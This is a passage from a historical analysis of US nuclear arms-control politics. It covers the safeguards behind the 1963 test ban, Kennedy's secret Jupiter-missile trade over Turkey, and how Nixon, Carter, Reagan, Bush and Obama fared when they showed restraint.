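| Laboratories | $45.9 million | $49.8 million |
| Readiness for atmospheric tests | $88.0 million | $77.4 million |
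| Detection and intelligence | $101.1 million | $127.6 million |
| Total | $244.5 million | $277.4 million |

Together, the department's 1964 spending, the commission's extra $109.8 million and the new buildings come to about $370 million, less than 1 percent of annual American defense spending, which was then about $50 billion. This total overstates the cost of the treaty, because some of the money went to work already under way. Kennedy had told reporters in August that dredging had begun at Johnston Island, a Pacific test base, in case the United States ever had to resume atmospheric tests.

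Hosmer, who sat on the subcommittee that held the October hearing, thought the effort was too small. He estimated that the safeguards would cost about $1 billion for construction and equipment, then $250 million a year. As a member of the House, he had no vote on the treaty, but he treated the safeguards as promises that Congress should enforce.

The table *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006* shows what happened to testing.

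| Year | American atmospheric tests | American underground tests | Soviet underground tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 1962 | 39 | 57 | 1 |
| 1963 | 4 | 43 | 0 |
| 1964 | 0 | 45 | 9 |
| 1965 | 0 | 38 | 14 |
| 1966 | 0 | 48 | 18 |
| 1967 | 0 | 42 | 17 |
| 1968 | 0 | 56 | 17 |

The United States averaged 50 underground tests a year in 1962 and 1963 and about 46 a year over the next five years. The safeguards therefore kept testing close to the level the laboratories had reached while rushing to beat a ban, but did not increase it. Of the 836 American underground tests that Norris and Cochran count, 720 took place after the treaty was signed. The treaty also moved the competition to underground testing, in which the United States had more experience. From 1964 to 1968 the United States carried out 229 underground tests, about three times the Soviet total of 75.

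The safeguards made the test ban a much smaller concession. Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric promised the Senate that underground tests would pursue as many of the goals of unrestricted testing as feasible. According to the Congressional Research Service, Defense Department official Carl Walske said in 1971 that tests since 1963 had been essential to the new Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles. The safeguards also outlasted the politics that produced them. The Joint Chiefs were still reporting on them in 1977, and Congress did not forbid spending on readiness for atmospheric tests until 1993.

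### The speech, Cuba or compensation

The record contains no clear example of a senator or general who softened between the June speech and the start of bargaining over safeguards, as would be expected if the speech had kept opposition low. More than 30 senators had already backed a limited ban, Goldwater and Hosmer were unmoved, and most letters from the public were about freight rates. By September senators wanted assurances about weapons laboratories, Cuba and East Germany, which had little to do with how Americans thought about the Cold War.

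When Kennedy addressed the whole country, he dropped the call for self-examination and emphasized detection, underground testing and continued strength, which also suggests that he did not think the June argument would win the Senate. The new emphasis probably helped, because senators could check these arguments with expert witnesses. The June speech could have helped mainly by encouraging Moscow to finish the negotiations, but even that is uncertain because Khrushchev had already been willing to talk.

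Kennedy's reputation after the missile crisis is a more plausible influence, but it is difficult to measure. Charges of weakness were less convincing against a president who had made Khrushchev withdraw missiles from Cuba, and Kennedy reminded viewers in July of his resolve there. His Gallup approval rating had jumped to the mid-70s after the crisis but was back in the low 60s by the summer of 1963. His reputation for firmness could have lasted longer than the jump in approval. But the crisis also left Soviet troops in Cuba, which gave opponents an argument against the treaty.

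Compensation has the best documentary support. The Joint Chiefs wrote down their conditions, Kennedy accepted them, and Everett Dirksen, the Senate's Republican leader, asked for them in writing. The treaty needed 66 of the 99 votes cast. Only 55 Democrats voted for it, so Kennedy needed at least 11 Republicans. The treaty would have failed if 15 of its 80 supporters had changed sides. United opposition from the Joint Chiefs, or opposition from Dirksen, could well have moved that many.

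The safeguards, though important, required little of Kennedy, and he would have wanted many of them anyway. Underground testing was under way before the treaty, and no president would have closed the weapons laboratories in 1963. The doubtful senators mainly gained a public commitment that they could hold Kennedy to and cite to their voters. The commitment was credible because the treaty was limited and let the laboratories go on testing. Clinton could not offer continued testing under the complete ban that the Senate rejected in 1999.

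## The secret removal of missiles from Turkey after the Cuban crisis

To help end the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy promised Moscow that he would remove American nuclear missiles from Turkey, on condition that neither side mention the bargain in public. Almost nobody knew about the concession, so he never had to defend it as he did the test ban nine months later, when he spoke on television and answered senators' doubts in writing. The missiles were gone by the end of April 1963, and American officials denied the deal for about 25 years.

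### The promise

On October 22, 1962, Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union had put nuclear missiles in Cuba, and ordered a naval blockade. Four days later Khrushchev privately offered to withdraw them if the United States pledged not to invade the island. On October 27 he publicly added the condition that the United States also remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. The Jupiters had become operational only that March, but Kennedy's officials already thought them obsolete and too easy to destroy on the ground.

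That evening the president's brother Robert, the attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, alone. *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (Dobrynin, 1962) records that when Dobrynin asked about Turkey, Kennedy replied that the president saw no insurmountable difficulty if that was the only obstacle to a settlement. Withdrawing the missiles would take four or five months. But Kennedy said the president could not discuss this publicly, because NATO had formally approved the bases and a unilateral American announcement would tear the alliance apart. He added that only two or three other people in Washington knew.

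Robert Kennedy (1962) gave the secretary of state a different account in *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin*. He wrote that he had told Dobrynin there could be "no quid pro quo" and that any decision was up to NATO. He then wrote that he had mentioned four or five months and said he was sure the matter could be resolved, but someone crossed out that sentence by hand. Kennedy and Dobrynin therefore agreed that Moscow had received an assurance with a timetable, but differed over whether to call it a deal. The deletion suggests that someone wanted to keep any promise out of even a top-secret file.

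Khrushchev tried to get the promise in writing. On October 29 Dobrynin delivered Khrushchev's letter setting out the arrangement, and the next day Robert Kennedy handed it back. According to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022), Robert Kennedy said that the United States would keep its word, but that such a letter might surface one day and "cause irreparable harm to my political career." Dobrynin reported in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A. F. Dobrynin* (1962) that Robert Kennedy confirmed the "understanding" on Turkey, provided nobody connected it to Cuba.

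Returning the letter also weakened Moscow's ability to expose the president. In Yarhi-Milo's theory, a secret reassurance is believable because the recipient could expose the leader who gave it. Khrushchev still had Dobrynin's reports, but Kennedy could have dismissed them as Soviet inventions.

### Keeping it hidden

Burr and Nuti's *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis* counts nine American officials who knew of the deal, including the Kennedy brothers, Secretary of State Dean Rusk, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy and speechwriter Theodore Sorensen. The president kept it from four regular members of the ExComm, the group that advised him throughout the crisis. They were the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the Treasury secretary, the director of central intelligence and Vice President Lyndon Johnson, according to Max Holland's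 *What Did LBJ Know About the Cuban Missile Crisis?*, published by History News Network.

Kennedy began misleading people within hours of Khrushchev's announcement on October 28 that the Soviet missiles would leave Cuba. His taping system recorded him telling former president Harry Truman that "we rejected" the demand to remove the missiles from Turkey. He gave Eisenhower and Herbert Hoover similar accounts.

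In December the *Saturday Evening Post* published an inside story of the crisis by two of Kennedy's friends, Stewart Alsop and Charles Bartlett. It made famous Rusk's remark that the two sides had been "eyeball to eyeball" until the Soviets blinked. Foreign Policy's *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (2022) notes that the article presented Kennedy as a leader who "never lost his nerve." The article was harsher on Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, who had urged Kennedy to consider trading missiles. It quoted an unnamed official as saying that "Adlai wanted a Munich," a reference to the 1938 agreement in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia.

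Kennedy sent word to Stevenson that the article did not represent his views. The historian Gregg Herken later concluded, based on Alsop's letters and his family's recollections, that Kennedy himself had penciled the Munich line into a draft. In a 1964 letter, Alsop told his editor that the president's role had to stay secret. Alsop had sent the marked manuscript back to Kennedy, and wrote that it had "long since been reduced to ashes." The claim about the exact words therefore depends partly on family memory, but the letters leave little doubt that Kennedy had a hand in the article.

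If Herken is right, Kennedy applied a very damaging label in American foreign policy to a trade he had just made himself. The line also suggests what he expected opponents to say about him if they learned of it.

Officials hid the reason for the removal but could not hide the removal itself, because Turkey had to agree to it. On January 3, 1963, a planning group decided to avoid the word "withdrawal" and speak of replacing the Jupiters, since Polaris submarines in the Mediterranean would take over from them. Washington also removed the 30 Jupiters in Italy. A policy of retiring obsolete missiles would have looked odd if it applied only to Turkey, the country Khrushchev had named.

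Rusk gave this explanation to senators in a closed session on January 25, recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on Cuban Developments* (1963). Bourke Hickenlooper, an Iowa Republican, asked whether the removal was in no way connected, "directly or indirectly," with the settlement over Cuba. "That is correct, sir," Rusk answered. McNamara also told Congress that there had been no deal.

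Most of what Rusk said about the missiles was true; he lied only about the link to Cuba. He had first discussed removing them with Turkey's foreign minister in April 1961, and a congressional committee had criticized them at about the same time. John McCone, the director of central intelligence, sat beside him and confirmed that in 1960 he had recommended replacing them with Polaris. McCone did not know about the trade, so he could support Rusk's account honestly.

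George Aiken, a Vermont Republican, asked Rusk why the United States had got nothing from Khrushchev in return if it had decided to remove the missiles anyway, and whether it had looked "soft." Rusk could only say that it would be hard to trade a modernization program for something. The true answer, that Khrushchev had taken his missiles out of Cuba, would have been far more impressive, but Kennedy had kept the bargain secret.

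The Air Force began taking the Jupiters down on April 1. On April 25, McNamara (1963) reported in *Note from Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* that the last one in Turkey "came down yesterday."

### What secrecy saved

The public took the news calmly. Nash (1997), in *The Other Missiles of October*, found that most editorials welcomed the change or at least accepted that it did not weaken Western defenses. Barry Goldwater asked on the Senate floor whether it was "part of some kind of deal," and John Stennis privately concluded that it was. Air Force generals, who had spent years installing the missiles, suspected the same. None of them could prove it, and the subject soon dropped out of the news.

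Kennedy also avoided an open quarrel in NATO. During the crisis, according to the transcript *ExComm Meeting of the NSC on the Missile Crisis*, Paul Nitze of the Defense Department said the American ambassador thought removing the missiles was "absolutely anathema" to the Turks. Turkey accepted their removal in early 1963 in return for conventional arms and faster delivery of fighter aircraft, some of which had been meant for Taiwan. A Polaris submarine visited the Turkish port of Izmir in April to show that the United States was still committed. French officers called the change a swindle, but Nash considers the effect on the alliance negligible.

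Some allies had guessed the truth. In January Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, visited Rome and found that almost every senior Italian he met suspected an agreement with Moscow. Prime Minister Amintore Fanfani asked Kennedy and McNamara whether there was one, and both denied it. Secrecy gave governments like Italy's an official story to repeat more than it kept them from suspecting a deal.

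The removal is mixed evidence on whether confident rhetoric can make restraint less politically damaging. Kennedy defended it in public by saying that a better weapon was replacing the missiles, and this worked well. The military's estimates, which Nash reports, supported this claim. They rated Polaris 27 percent more reliable than the Jupiter and far more likely to survive an attack. But Kennedy did not trust the same argument to protect him if people learned that he had also made a trade.

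The trade would have been easy to praise on its merits. The United States gave up missiles it already wanted to replace, and the Soviet Union removed new ones from an island 90 miles from Florida. But Kennedy would have been seen bargaining under threat, without consulting an ally, ten days before congressional elections. He was still cautious in February 1963, when he told the journalist Ben Bradlee that 17,000 Soviet troops in Cuba looked different once you remembered the 27,000 American troops in Turkey. He told Bradlee not to repeat it, because it wasn't "wise politically" to see Khrushchev's problems that way.

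Nobody knows how much disclosing the missile trade would have hurt Kennedy politically. The public had just spent nearly a week fearing nuclear war, and many people might have forgiven the trade. His secrecy shows that he expected political damage, though he may have been too pessimistic.

### How the secret came out

After President Kennedy's assassination, his aides kept the secret and left it out of their early memoirs. Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis, *Thirteen Days*, appeared in 1969, a year after his death. It recounts that he told Dobrynin he expected the Jupiters to be gone soon after the crisis, but it presents this as a forecast rather than part of a bargain.

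Historians came close to establishing the deal before the participants admitted it. In 1980, Barton Bernstein's *Cuban Missile Crisis* used newly released records to show that President Kennedy had privately made a "hedged promise" to withdraw the missiles from Turkey. The Kennedy Library began releasing transcripts of his secret tapes in 1987. Bundy admitted the deal in a 1988 book, writing that "we denied in every forum that there was any deal."

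At a conference in Moscow in 1989, Dobrynin described his meeting with Robert Kennedy in detail. Sorensen then admitted that he had edited *Thirteen Days* and cut the passages in which Robert Kennedy's diary was "very explicit" that Turkey was part of the deal. By the time Dobrynin's cables became available, after the Soviet Union collapsed, the story that President Kennedy had forced Khrushchev to back down had gone largely uncorrected for a generation.

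### Khrushchev's version

Unlike Kennedy, Khrushchev could not hide his concession, because the whole world could watch his ships carry the missiles home. He presented the retreat as a success, saying that he had sent the missiles only to protect Cuba from invasion and that Kennedy's pledge not to invade had made them unnecessary. In *Of Myths and Missiles*, Sestanovich (2012) finds this account of why he sent them "not totally convincing."

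Khrushchev made the same argument to his allies. Two days after announcing the withdrawal from Cuba, he told the Czechoslovak leader Antonín Novotný, "I am of the opinion that we won." Minutes of the meeting, published in the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022), show that he also claimed credit for saving the peace. But he concealed the concession he had won on Turkey, telling Novotný that he had dropped that demand.

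Revealing the Turkish half of the deal would have made Khrushchev's claim of victory more convincing, because anyone could check that the Jupiters had gone, whereas the pledge not to invade Cuba was vague and a later president could ignore it. But it would also have undermined his explanation that he had acted to defend Cuba, since the missiles in Turkey had nothing to do with that. Fidel Castro saw this at once when, on a visit to Moscow in the spring of 1963, he heard Khrushchev read aloud, apparently by accident, from a document that revealed the swap. Castro later said it confirmed his belief that the Soviet Union had used Cuba as a token of exchange.

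Khrushchev's framing seems to have done him little good. China's leaders accused him of capitulating, and when his colleagues removed him from power in October 1964, his handling of Cuba was one of their complaints. Those colleagues probably knew that the United States had secretly agreed to withdraw its missiles from Turkey, but if so, that concession did not persuade them to keep him.

### Did the story make later compromise harder?

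Leslie Gelb, a former official who later led the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the concealment did lasting harm. Gelb (2012) argued in *The Myth That Screwed Up 50 Years of U.S. Foreign Policy* that Americans came to believe Kennedy had won "without giving an inch," so later presidents had to meet a standard of toughness that Kennedy had never met. He saw the effect in Washington's reluctance to concede anything to Iran over its nuclear program or to the Taliban in Afghanistan.

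Sestanovich objected that the public story already contained a compromise, since everyone knew about the pledge not to invade Cuba. He also argued that the threat of American force, more than any concession, made Khrushchev retreat. Before Khrushchev heard about the offer on Turkey, he had told his colleagues he would back down. Americans didn't know about that offer, but on this view the lesson they drew about firmness was still roughly right.

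Officials drew lessons from the crisis without knowing about the trade. About two weeks after it ended, a Pentagon office finished a study which concluded that readiness for "serious military action" had produced the success. In the spring of 1963, Bundy said the crisis had "extraordinary pedagogical importance," according to Commentary's *The Missiles of October*, though he, unlike the Pentagon's analysts, knew about the trade. This shows that a mistaken lesson was circulating, but Gelb's argument also requires evidence that the lesson changed a decision.

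Vietnam is the usual example of the harm this secrecy may have done. Johnson never learned of the trade, and Holland argues that he therefore overrated what carefully measured force could achieve against a Communist government. But Holland found only a few references to the missile crisis on Johnson's White House tapes, and concedes that knowing the truth might not have changed Johnson's decisions. Johnson also had other reasons to fight, including, according to *No Good Choices*, his belief that backing away from Vietnam in 1965 would have killed his domestic reforms in Congress.

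The officials who knew the secret are a better test. Rusk, McNamara and Bundy all knew that Kennedy had traded missiles, and all three supported sending American troops to Vietnam in 1965. George Ball, another of the nine who knew, argued against it, so knowing about the trade evidently did not decide which side an official took. The secret could still have had an effect through public opinion, since even advisers who knew about the trade had to consider what voters would expect of a president.

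The Senate approved the test ban less than a year after the crisis, which also counts against a simple version of Gelb's claim. The false story may have made compromise easier for Kennedy, because he had supposedly faced Khrushchev down. Gelb's argument is mostly about Kennedy's successors, who had no such victory to point to and may have found compromise harder because of the story.

If the myth was holding presidents back, the disclosures of the late 1980s should have helped them. Yet Gelb still blamed it in a 2012 interview, *Lessons From the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Gelb and Gwertzman, 2012), explaining that people knew about the trade but hadn't grasped its significance. He may be right, since people can go on believing a famous story after it has been corrected. But he also acknowledged that Americans had disliked compromising with enemies long before 1962, and that dislike would explain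 both why Kennedy hid the trade and why later presidents hesitated to compromise.

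## Later presidents from Nixon to Obama

Kennedy hid the missile trade and won the test ban partly with promises to the military. Five of his successors showed restraint publicly, with very different results. Richard Nixon gave up germ weapons in 1969, and hawks hardly complained. Jimmy Carter only postponed a new warhead in 1978, and a London newspaper called him weak and scared. Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush later gave up far more than Carter, and Barack Obama won a fairly modest treaty after months of bargaining. All five described their restraint as safe or sensible, so that description can't explain most of the difference in results.

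### Nixon gives up germ weapons, 1969

On November 25, 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would renounce all biological weapons, confine its research to defense and dispose of its stocks. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) said that germ warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. He hoped the American example would contribute to peace. He did not claim that the country was strong enough to do without the weapons, or that they were useless.

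Nixon's government had reasoned that way in private. A six-month review involving every relevant agency had concluded that germ weapons gave the United States no compelling military advantage. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire later recalled him saying that the country would never use germs and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. On that view, the nuclear arsenal already deterred such an attack, so Nixon could give up germ weapons at little risk.

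Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* suggests that Nixon also had a foreign audience in mind. Secret American field trials had shown that germ weapons could kill on a huge scale, and Washington feared that poorer countries would adopt them as a cheap substitute for the atomic bomb. Most leaders who play down a concession risk disappointing a rival, but Nixon wanted other governments to believe, wrongly, that the weapons he was giving up were not worth the effort.

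Most reactions at home and abroad were favorable. Nixon also had something to gain, since critics were attacking the United States over its use of toxic herbicides in Vietnam. Opposition came from people who wanted him to go further. He had asked the Senate to approve the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the first use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but he held that it did not cover herbicides or tear gas, and leading senators disagreed. According to the Office of the Historian, the Senate approved neither the protocol nor the new international convention against biological weapons during Nixon's first term. It approved both in December 1974, after he had resigned.

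The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own germ weapons program, as Boris Yeltsin admitted twenty years later. Nixon escaped blame while in office because Americans did not know about the program. He had arguably limited the damage by giving up a weapon the United States did not rely on.

### Carter postpones the neutron bomb, 1978

The neutron bomb was a small hydrogen warhead that killed mainly by radiation and caused less blast than other nuclear weapons. NATO commanders wanted it to stop Soviet tanks in West Germany without flattening the country. The Nixon and Ford administrations had approved it in secret, and it became public in 1977 when a *Washington Post* reporter found it in the Pentagon budget.

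Carter disliked the neutron bomb but defended it. In July 1977 he pressed Congress to fund it and wrote to Senator John Stennis that it would strengthen deterrence. His officials then spent about eight months trying to persuade European governments to support a plan under which the United States would build the warheads, offer Moscow a deal to give them up, and deploy them if Moscow refused. The allies were close to agreeing in March 1978 when Carter called off the plan. He leaned towards canceling the weapon until the news leaked and Congress, the West Germans and his own advisers objected.

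Carter (1978), in *Enhanced Radiation Weapons Statement by the President*, announced on April 7 that he would "defer" production of the weapons and that his final decision would depend partly on how much restraint the Soviet Union showed. In the meantime, he ordered new warheads for the Lance missile and the 8-inch gun, designed so that the army could add the neutron components later, and promised to keep strengthening American forces. He gave up almost nothing he could not take back, while pressing the Soviet Union to show restraint and insisting that the military competition would continue.

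The reaction was nevertheless fierce. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Carter and the Neutron Bomb*, a television discussion broadcast three days later, opened by saying that nothing else Carter had done in foreign affairs had brought such criticism. The Paris newspaper *L'Aurore* ran the headline "Carter gives in to Brezhnev." Former president Gerald Ford attacked the decision, and so did Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat and the weapon's main supporter in the Senate. Nunn said Carter was left with "an invisible bargaining chip," because Moscow already had three times as many tanks and would not make concessions over a weapon the Americans lacked the courage to build.

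Ted Weiss, a Democratic congressman from New York, argued for restraint on the same program. He thought that any use of nuclear weapons on a battlefield would lead to all-out war, and that if America showed restraint, the Russians should too. They did not, and the Soviet news agency Tass dismissed the deferral as an attempt to make Europeans more willing to accept the bomb later, according to The Press' *Moscow* (1978).

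Much of the anger concerned how Carter had decided. Nunn complained that the United States had brought the Europeans to the table and then "jerked the rug out from under them." The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, had used up political capital persuading his own party. Carter had also argued for the weapon less than nine months earlier. He therefore faced an audience cost for reversing himself as well as criticism for the concession, and we can't tell how much each contributed to the anger.

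Reagan ordered production of the neutron bomb in 1981 but kept the warheads in storage, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Neutron Bomb* recounts. Neither he nor Carter put neutron weapons in Europe, though Reagan, unlike Carter, could have flown his there in a crisis. Reagan got credit for firmness while holding back from the step that most frightened Europeans.

The episode made Carter's government more determined to look firm. ADST, which publishes the recollections of American diplomats, links it to NATO's 1979 decision to deploy the new medium-range missiles in Europe that Reagan later traded away.

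### SALT II

In a 1977 speech at Notre Dame, Carter said that Americans, confident of their future, were "free of that inordinate fear of communism." Two years later he needed the Senate's approval for SALT II, which limited each side to 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers, and later to 2,250. He argued that the treaty served American security and did not depend on trust, because the United States could monitor it from outside Soviet territory. Kennedy had defended the test ban in much the same way.

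Carter also offered compensation. He approved the MX, a large new land-based missile, days before he signed the treaty in June 1979, and later promised bigger defense budgets. The Press' *Neutron bomb wait* (1978) had already suggested that Carter might order the neutron bomb into production to bargain with a skeptical Senate.

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat, likened the treaty to appeasement. According to Granieri in *It's Only Easy in Retrospect*, Reagan, by then preparing to run for president, objected that it only limited the growth of arsenals when it should have reduced them, and he was sure that the Soviets cheated. Events also hurt Carter. A dispute over a Soviet brigade in Cuba delayed the Senate's work in the fall, and in November Iranian militants took American diplomats hostage.

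SALT II was already in serious trouble before Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan at the end of December 1979. A few days earlier, the Senate Armed Services Committee had adopted a report finding that the treaty, as it stood, was not in the interest of national security. Ten members voted for the report, seven abstained and nobody opposed it, although Democrats controlled the committee. In January, after the invasion, Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside.

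Reagan then kept broadly to the treaty's limits until 1986. He said he would do so as long as Moscow did, while he rebuilt American forces. Conservatives grumbled, but observing an agreement he had himself condemned hurt him far less politically than the treaty had hurt Carter.

### Reagan's speech and the INF Treaty

In a televised address on January 16, 1984, Reagan said that the United States was in its strongest position in years to work with Moscow (Reagan Library, 1984). By then he had spent three years expanding the armed forces, the first of NATO's new missiles had arrived in Europe, and Soviet negotiators had walked out of the arms talks. He argued that Soviet leaders would compromise only if they got something for it, and that "America can now offer something in return." He quoted Kennedy's American University speech on common interests and repeated the zero option, his proposal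 to abolish medium-range missiles on both sides.

Kennedy had used "strength" to mean self-control, but Reagan used it to mean weapons and economic growth. He argued that a country had to build these up before it could use them to bargain. A hawk could accept that argument without softening towards the Soviet Union.

The speech made no concessions. Reagan wrote in his diary that he wanted to counter Soviet propaganda about his sincerity and hold the door open, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Americans generally welcomed the speech, though some thought he was trying to win re-election. Tass called it propaganda. The speech achieved little in the short run, which is easy to forget because it fits so well with Reagan's later success.

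A treaty became possible only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. In February 1987 he offered to negotiate a separate agreement on medium-range missiles, without first requiring limits on Reagan's planned missile defense, the Strategic Defense Initiative. The National Security Archive (2019) notes that most of the boldest proposals that year, for deeper cuts and more intrusive inspections, came from the Soviet side. Reagan needed a success too. He was struggling with the Iran-Contra scandal, in which his officials had secretly sold arms to Iran and used the money to fund Nicaraguan rebels. In December 1986 he wrote in his diary that 60 percent of the public thought he was not telling the truth.

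The INF Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed on December 8, 1987, eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between about 300 and 3,400 miles. The Soviet Union eventually destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The treaty was still an American concession, because Moscow badly wanted the American missiles out of Europe. Henry Kissinger and Nixon warned that removing them would leave Western Europe more exposed to the larger Soviet armies.

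Conservatives attacked Reagan over the treaty despite his record. *National Review*, which had done much to promote his career, called the agreement "Reagan's Suicide Pact" on its cover. The Los Angeles Times' *Conservatives Hit Reagan on Treaty* reported that Howard Phillips, who led a conservative lobbying group, called him "a useful idiot for Soviet propaganda." Of the Republicans running to succeed him, only Vice President Bush supported the treaty at that point. Reagan answered his critics with little of the calm of a confident leader. He said that they did not understand the treaty's inspection provisions, and that some of them had accepted, deep down, that war was inevitable.

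The attacks were loud but came from a narrow group. Los Angeles Times' *Arms Pact Sparks Disagreement* noted that Phillips had criticized Reagan for years and that his ally Richard Viguerie had backed other candidates for the 1980 nomination. Los Angeles Times' *GOP* found no sign in the limited polling that opposition on the right would grow much beyond 20 percent. Caspar Weinberger, who had just left office as Reagan's hawkish defense secretary, endorsed the treaty. Bob Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate, challenged Reagan at a White House meeting on December 4 but announced his support on December 17. Dole had said all along that he wanted to study the text, so we can't tell whether Reagan's arguments, the inspection rules, or the popularity of the summit in between persuaded him.

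The Senate approved the INF Treaty on May 27, 1988, by 93 votes to 5. Even optimistic supporters had expected about 10 senators to oppose it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5*. Senators had already defeated a series of hostile amendments. They voted 89 to 8 to set aside one that would have delayed the treaty until Reagan certified that Moscow was complying with SALT II, according to Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 570* (1988).

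Democrats won most of the concessions made to get the INF treaty approved. The Foreign Service Journal (2012) recalls that they sought commitments on other matters before letting the treaty reach a vote, and that Nunn's objections to its wording sent the negotiators back to Geneva. Robert Byrd, the Democratic majority leader, secured a condition that no president could reinterpret a treaty without the Senate's consent. This mattered because Reagan's government had tried to reinterpret the 1972 treaty on missile defenses to allow more testing. Hawks got no new weapon in return for their votes, though military spending had already been higher for seven years.

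Kenneth Adelman, who directed Reagan's arms control agency, later recalled that conservatives thought Carter's wish to eliminate nuclear weapons "was the stupidest thing we'd ever heard." They then found that Reagan, their own hero, went further than Carter, but most of them stayed with him.

### Bush cuts without a treaty, 1991

In August 1991, Communist hardliners tried and failed to overthrow Gorbachev. On September 27, Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, including artillery shells. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, take its bombers off constant alert and cancel several missile programs. He acted without a treaty because negotiations would have kept the weapons in place for years.

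Bush presented the cuts as leadership. "America must lead again," he said in the address (George H.W. Bush Library, 1991). He told viewers that the country could "safely afford" these steps, that a surprise Soviet invasion of Western Europe was no longer realistic, and that the Joint Chiefs of Staff wholeheartedly endorsed every measure. He invited Moscow to match him and asked Congress to fully fund the B-2 bomber and missile defense.

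Bush's speech closely resembles Carter's 1978 statement. Both presidents held back first, called on the Soviet Union to respond and promised to keep modernizing. But Bush gave up far more, and this time the complaints were mostly that he had not gone far enough. In the Los Angeles Times article *Weapons Experts React Favorably*, one specialist doubted that he had made full use of a historic opportunity, and another wanted each country to cut its arsenal to 1,000 or 2,000 warheads. The Los Angeles Times editorial *A Tactical Move of Strategic Significance* praised the speech as "a unilateral blink," although Americans had used "blink" to describe Khrushchev's defeat after the Cuban crisis.

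On October 5, Gorbachev announced cuts that matched Bush's, according to History News Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016). Neither side agreed to inspections, and American officials later complained that Russia had not completed its cuts. That would have been a serious objection in 1979 but carried little weight in 1991.

Many of the weapons had also lost their purpose. The short-range ones were built to stop an invasion through Germany, which had since reunited, and could have hit countries that had just freed themselves from Moscow. Compensation does not explain Bush's easy reception. In January 1992 he ended B-2 production at 20 aircraft, far fewer than the air force had wanted, and hawks did little to punish him for that either. The cuts seem to have done him little political harm at home, but he made them on his own authority, so there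 is no Senate vote to confirm this.

### Obama pays for New START, 2010

Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed New START in April 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Opponents pointed out that Russia was already well under the limit on missiles and bombers, so the United States had more of those to cut. In return, the treaty brought back inspections in Russia, which had lapsed when an earlier treaty expired in December 2009.

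A year before he signed New START, Obama called for a world without nuclear weapons. Republicans took this as proof that he was naive, even though Reagan had wanted the same thing. Obama defended the treaty by arguing that the military needed its inspections and that he was continuing the work of Republican presidents. He said little about American confidence. Five Republican former secretaries of state, including Kissinger, published an article supporting the treaty, and the elder Bush also endorsed it.

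In May 2010 the Obama administration sent Congress a plan to spend $80 billion over ten years on the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads. Jon Kyl of Arizona, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, said this was not enough. In November the administration added about $4 billion over five years, which brought the ten-year total to roughly $85 billion. In December Obama also promised in writing to go ahead with missile defenses in Europe.

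Kyl voted against the treaty anyway. The money may have had more effect on two other Republicans, Lamar Alexander and Thad Cochran, who sat on the committee that approves federal spending. Obama wrote to them and two Democratic colleagues on December 20 to confirm that he would request the funds, and both Republicans voted for the treaty two days later. It passed 71 to 26 with the support of 13 Republicans and every Democrat, and would have failed if seven of its supporters had voted against it.

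Only part of the $85 billion was a payment for votes. Obama had asked for a large increase in the weapons budget in February 2010, before he signed the treaty, and any president would have had to repair some of the aging factories. The extra $4 billion in November is the clearest example of a payment for votes, since he offered it while Kyl was holding out. The case fits well with Kreps and her colleagues' finding that doves tend to give more compensation than hawks, though they developed the argument with New START in mind.

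### The cases compared

| Decision | Frame | Speaker's reputation | Rival at the time | Compensation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nixon, germ weapons, 1969 | The weapons are uncontrollable; set an example | Hawk | Hostile, but starting arms talks | None of note | Little opposition from hawks; treaties delayed until 1974 |
| Carter, neutron bomb, 1978 | Moscow should show restraint too; modernization continues | Dove | Building up | New warheads that could take neutron parts | Attacks from both parties and allied newspapers |
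| Carter, SALT II, 1979 | Serves American security; monitoring, not trust | Dove | Building up, then invading Afghanistan | MX missile, larger defense budgets | Withdrawn before a vote |
| Reagan, INF Treaty, 1987–88 | Strength made the deal possible; strict inspections | Hawk | Reforming and making large concessions | Earlier build-up for hawks; treaty condition for Democrats | Approved 93–5 |
| Bush, unilateral cuts, 1991 | Leadership; the country can safely afford it | Victor of the Gulf War, cautious towards Moscow | Close to collapse and eager to respond | Request for B-2 and missile defense money | No vote; Moscow matched the cuts |
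| Obama, New START, 2010 | Inspections; continuity with Republican presidents | Dove | Cooperating on some issues | About $85 billion over ten years; missile defense pledge | Approved 71–26 |

The way presidents framed arms control does little to explain whether they succeeded. Carter used almost every argument that later worked for Reagan or Bush. Wording may have mattered a little, since Reagan's talk of rearmament suited a hawkish audience better than Carter's talk of fear. But Carter also spoke of strength and ordered new weapons, and his critics still did not believe him.

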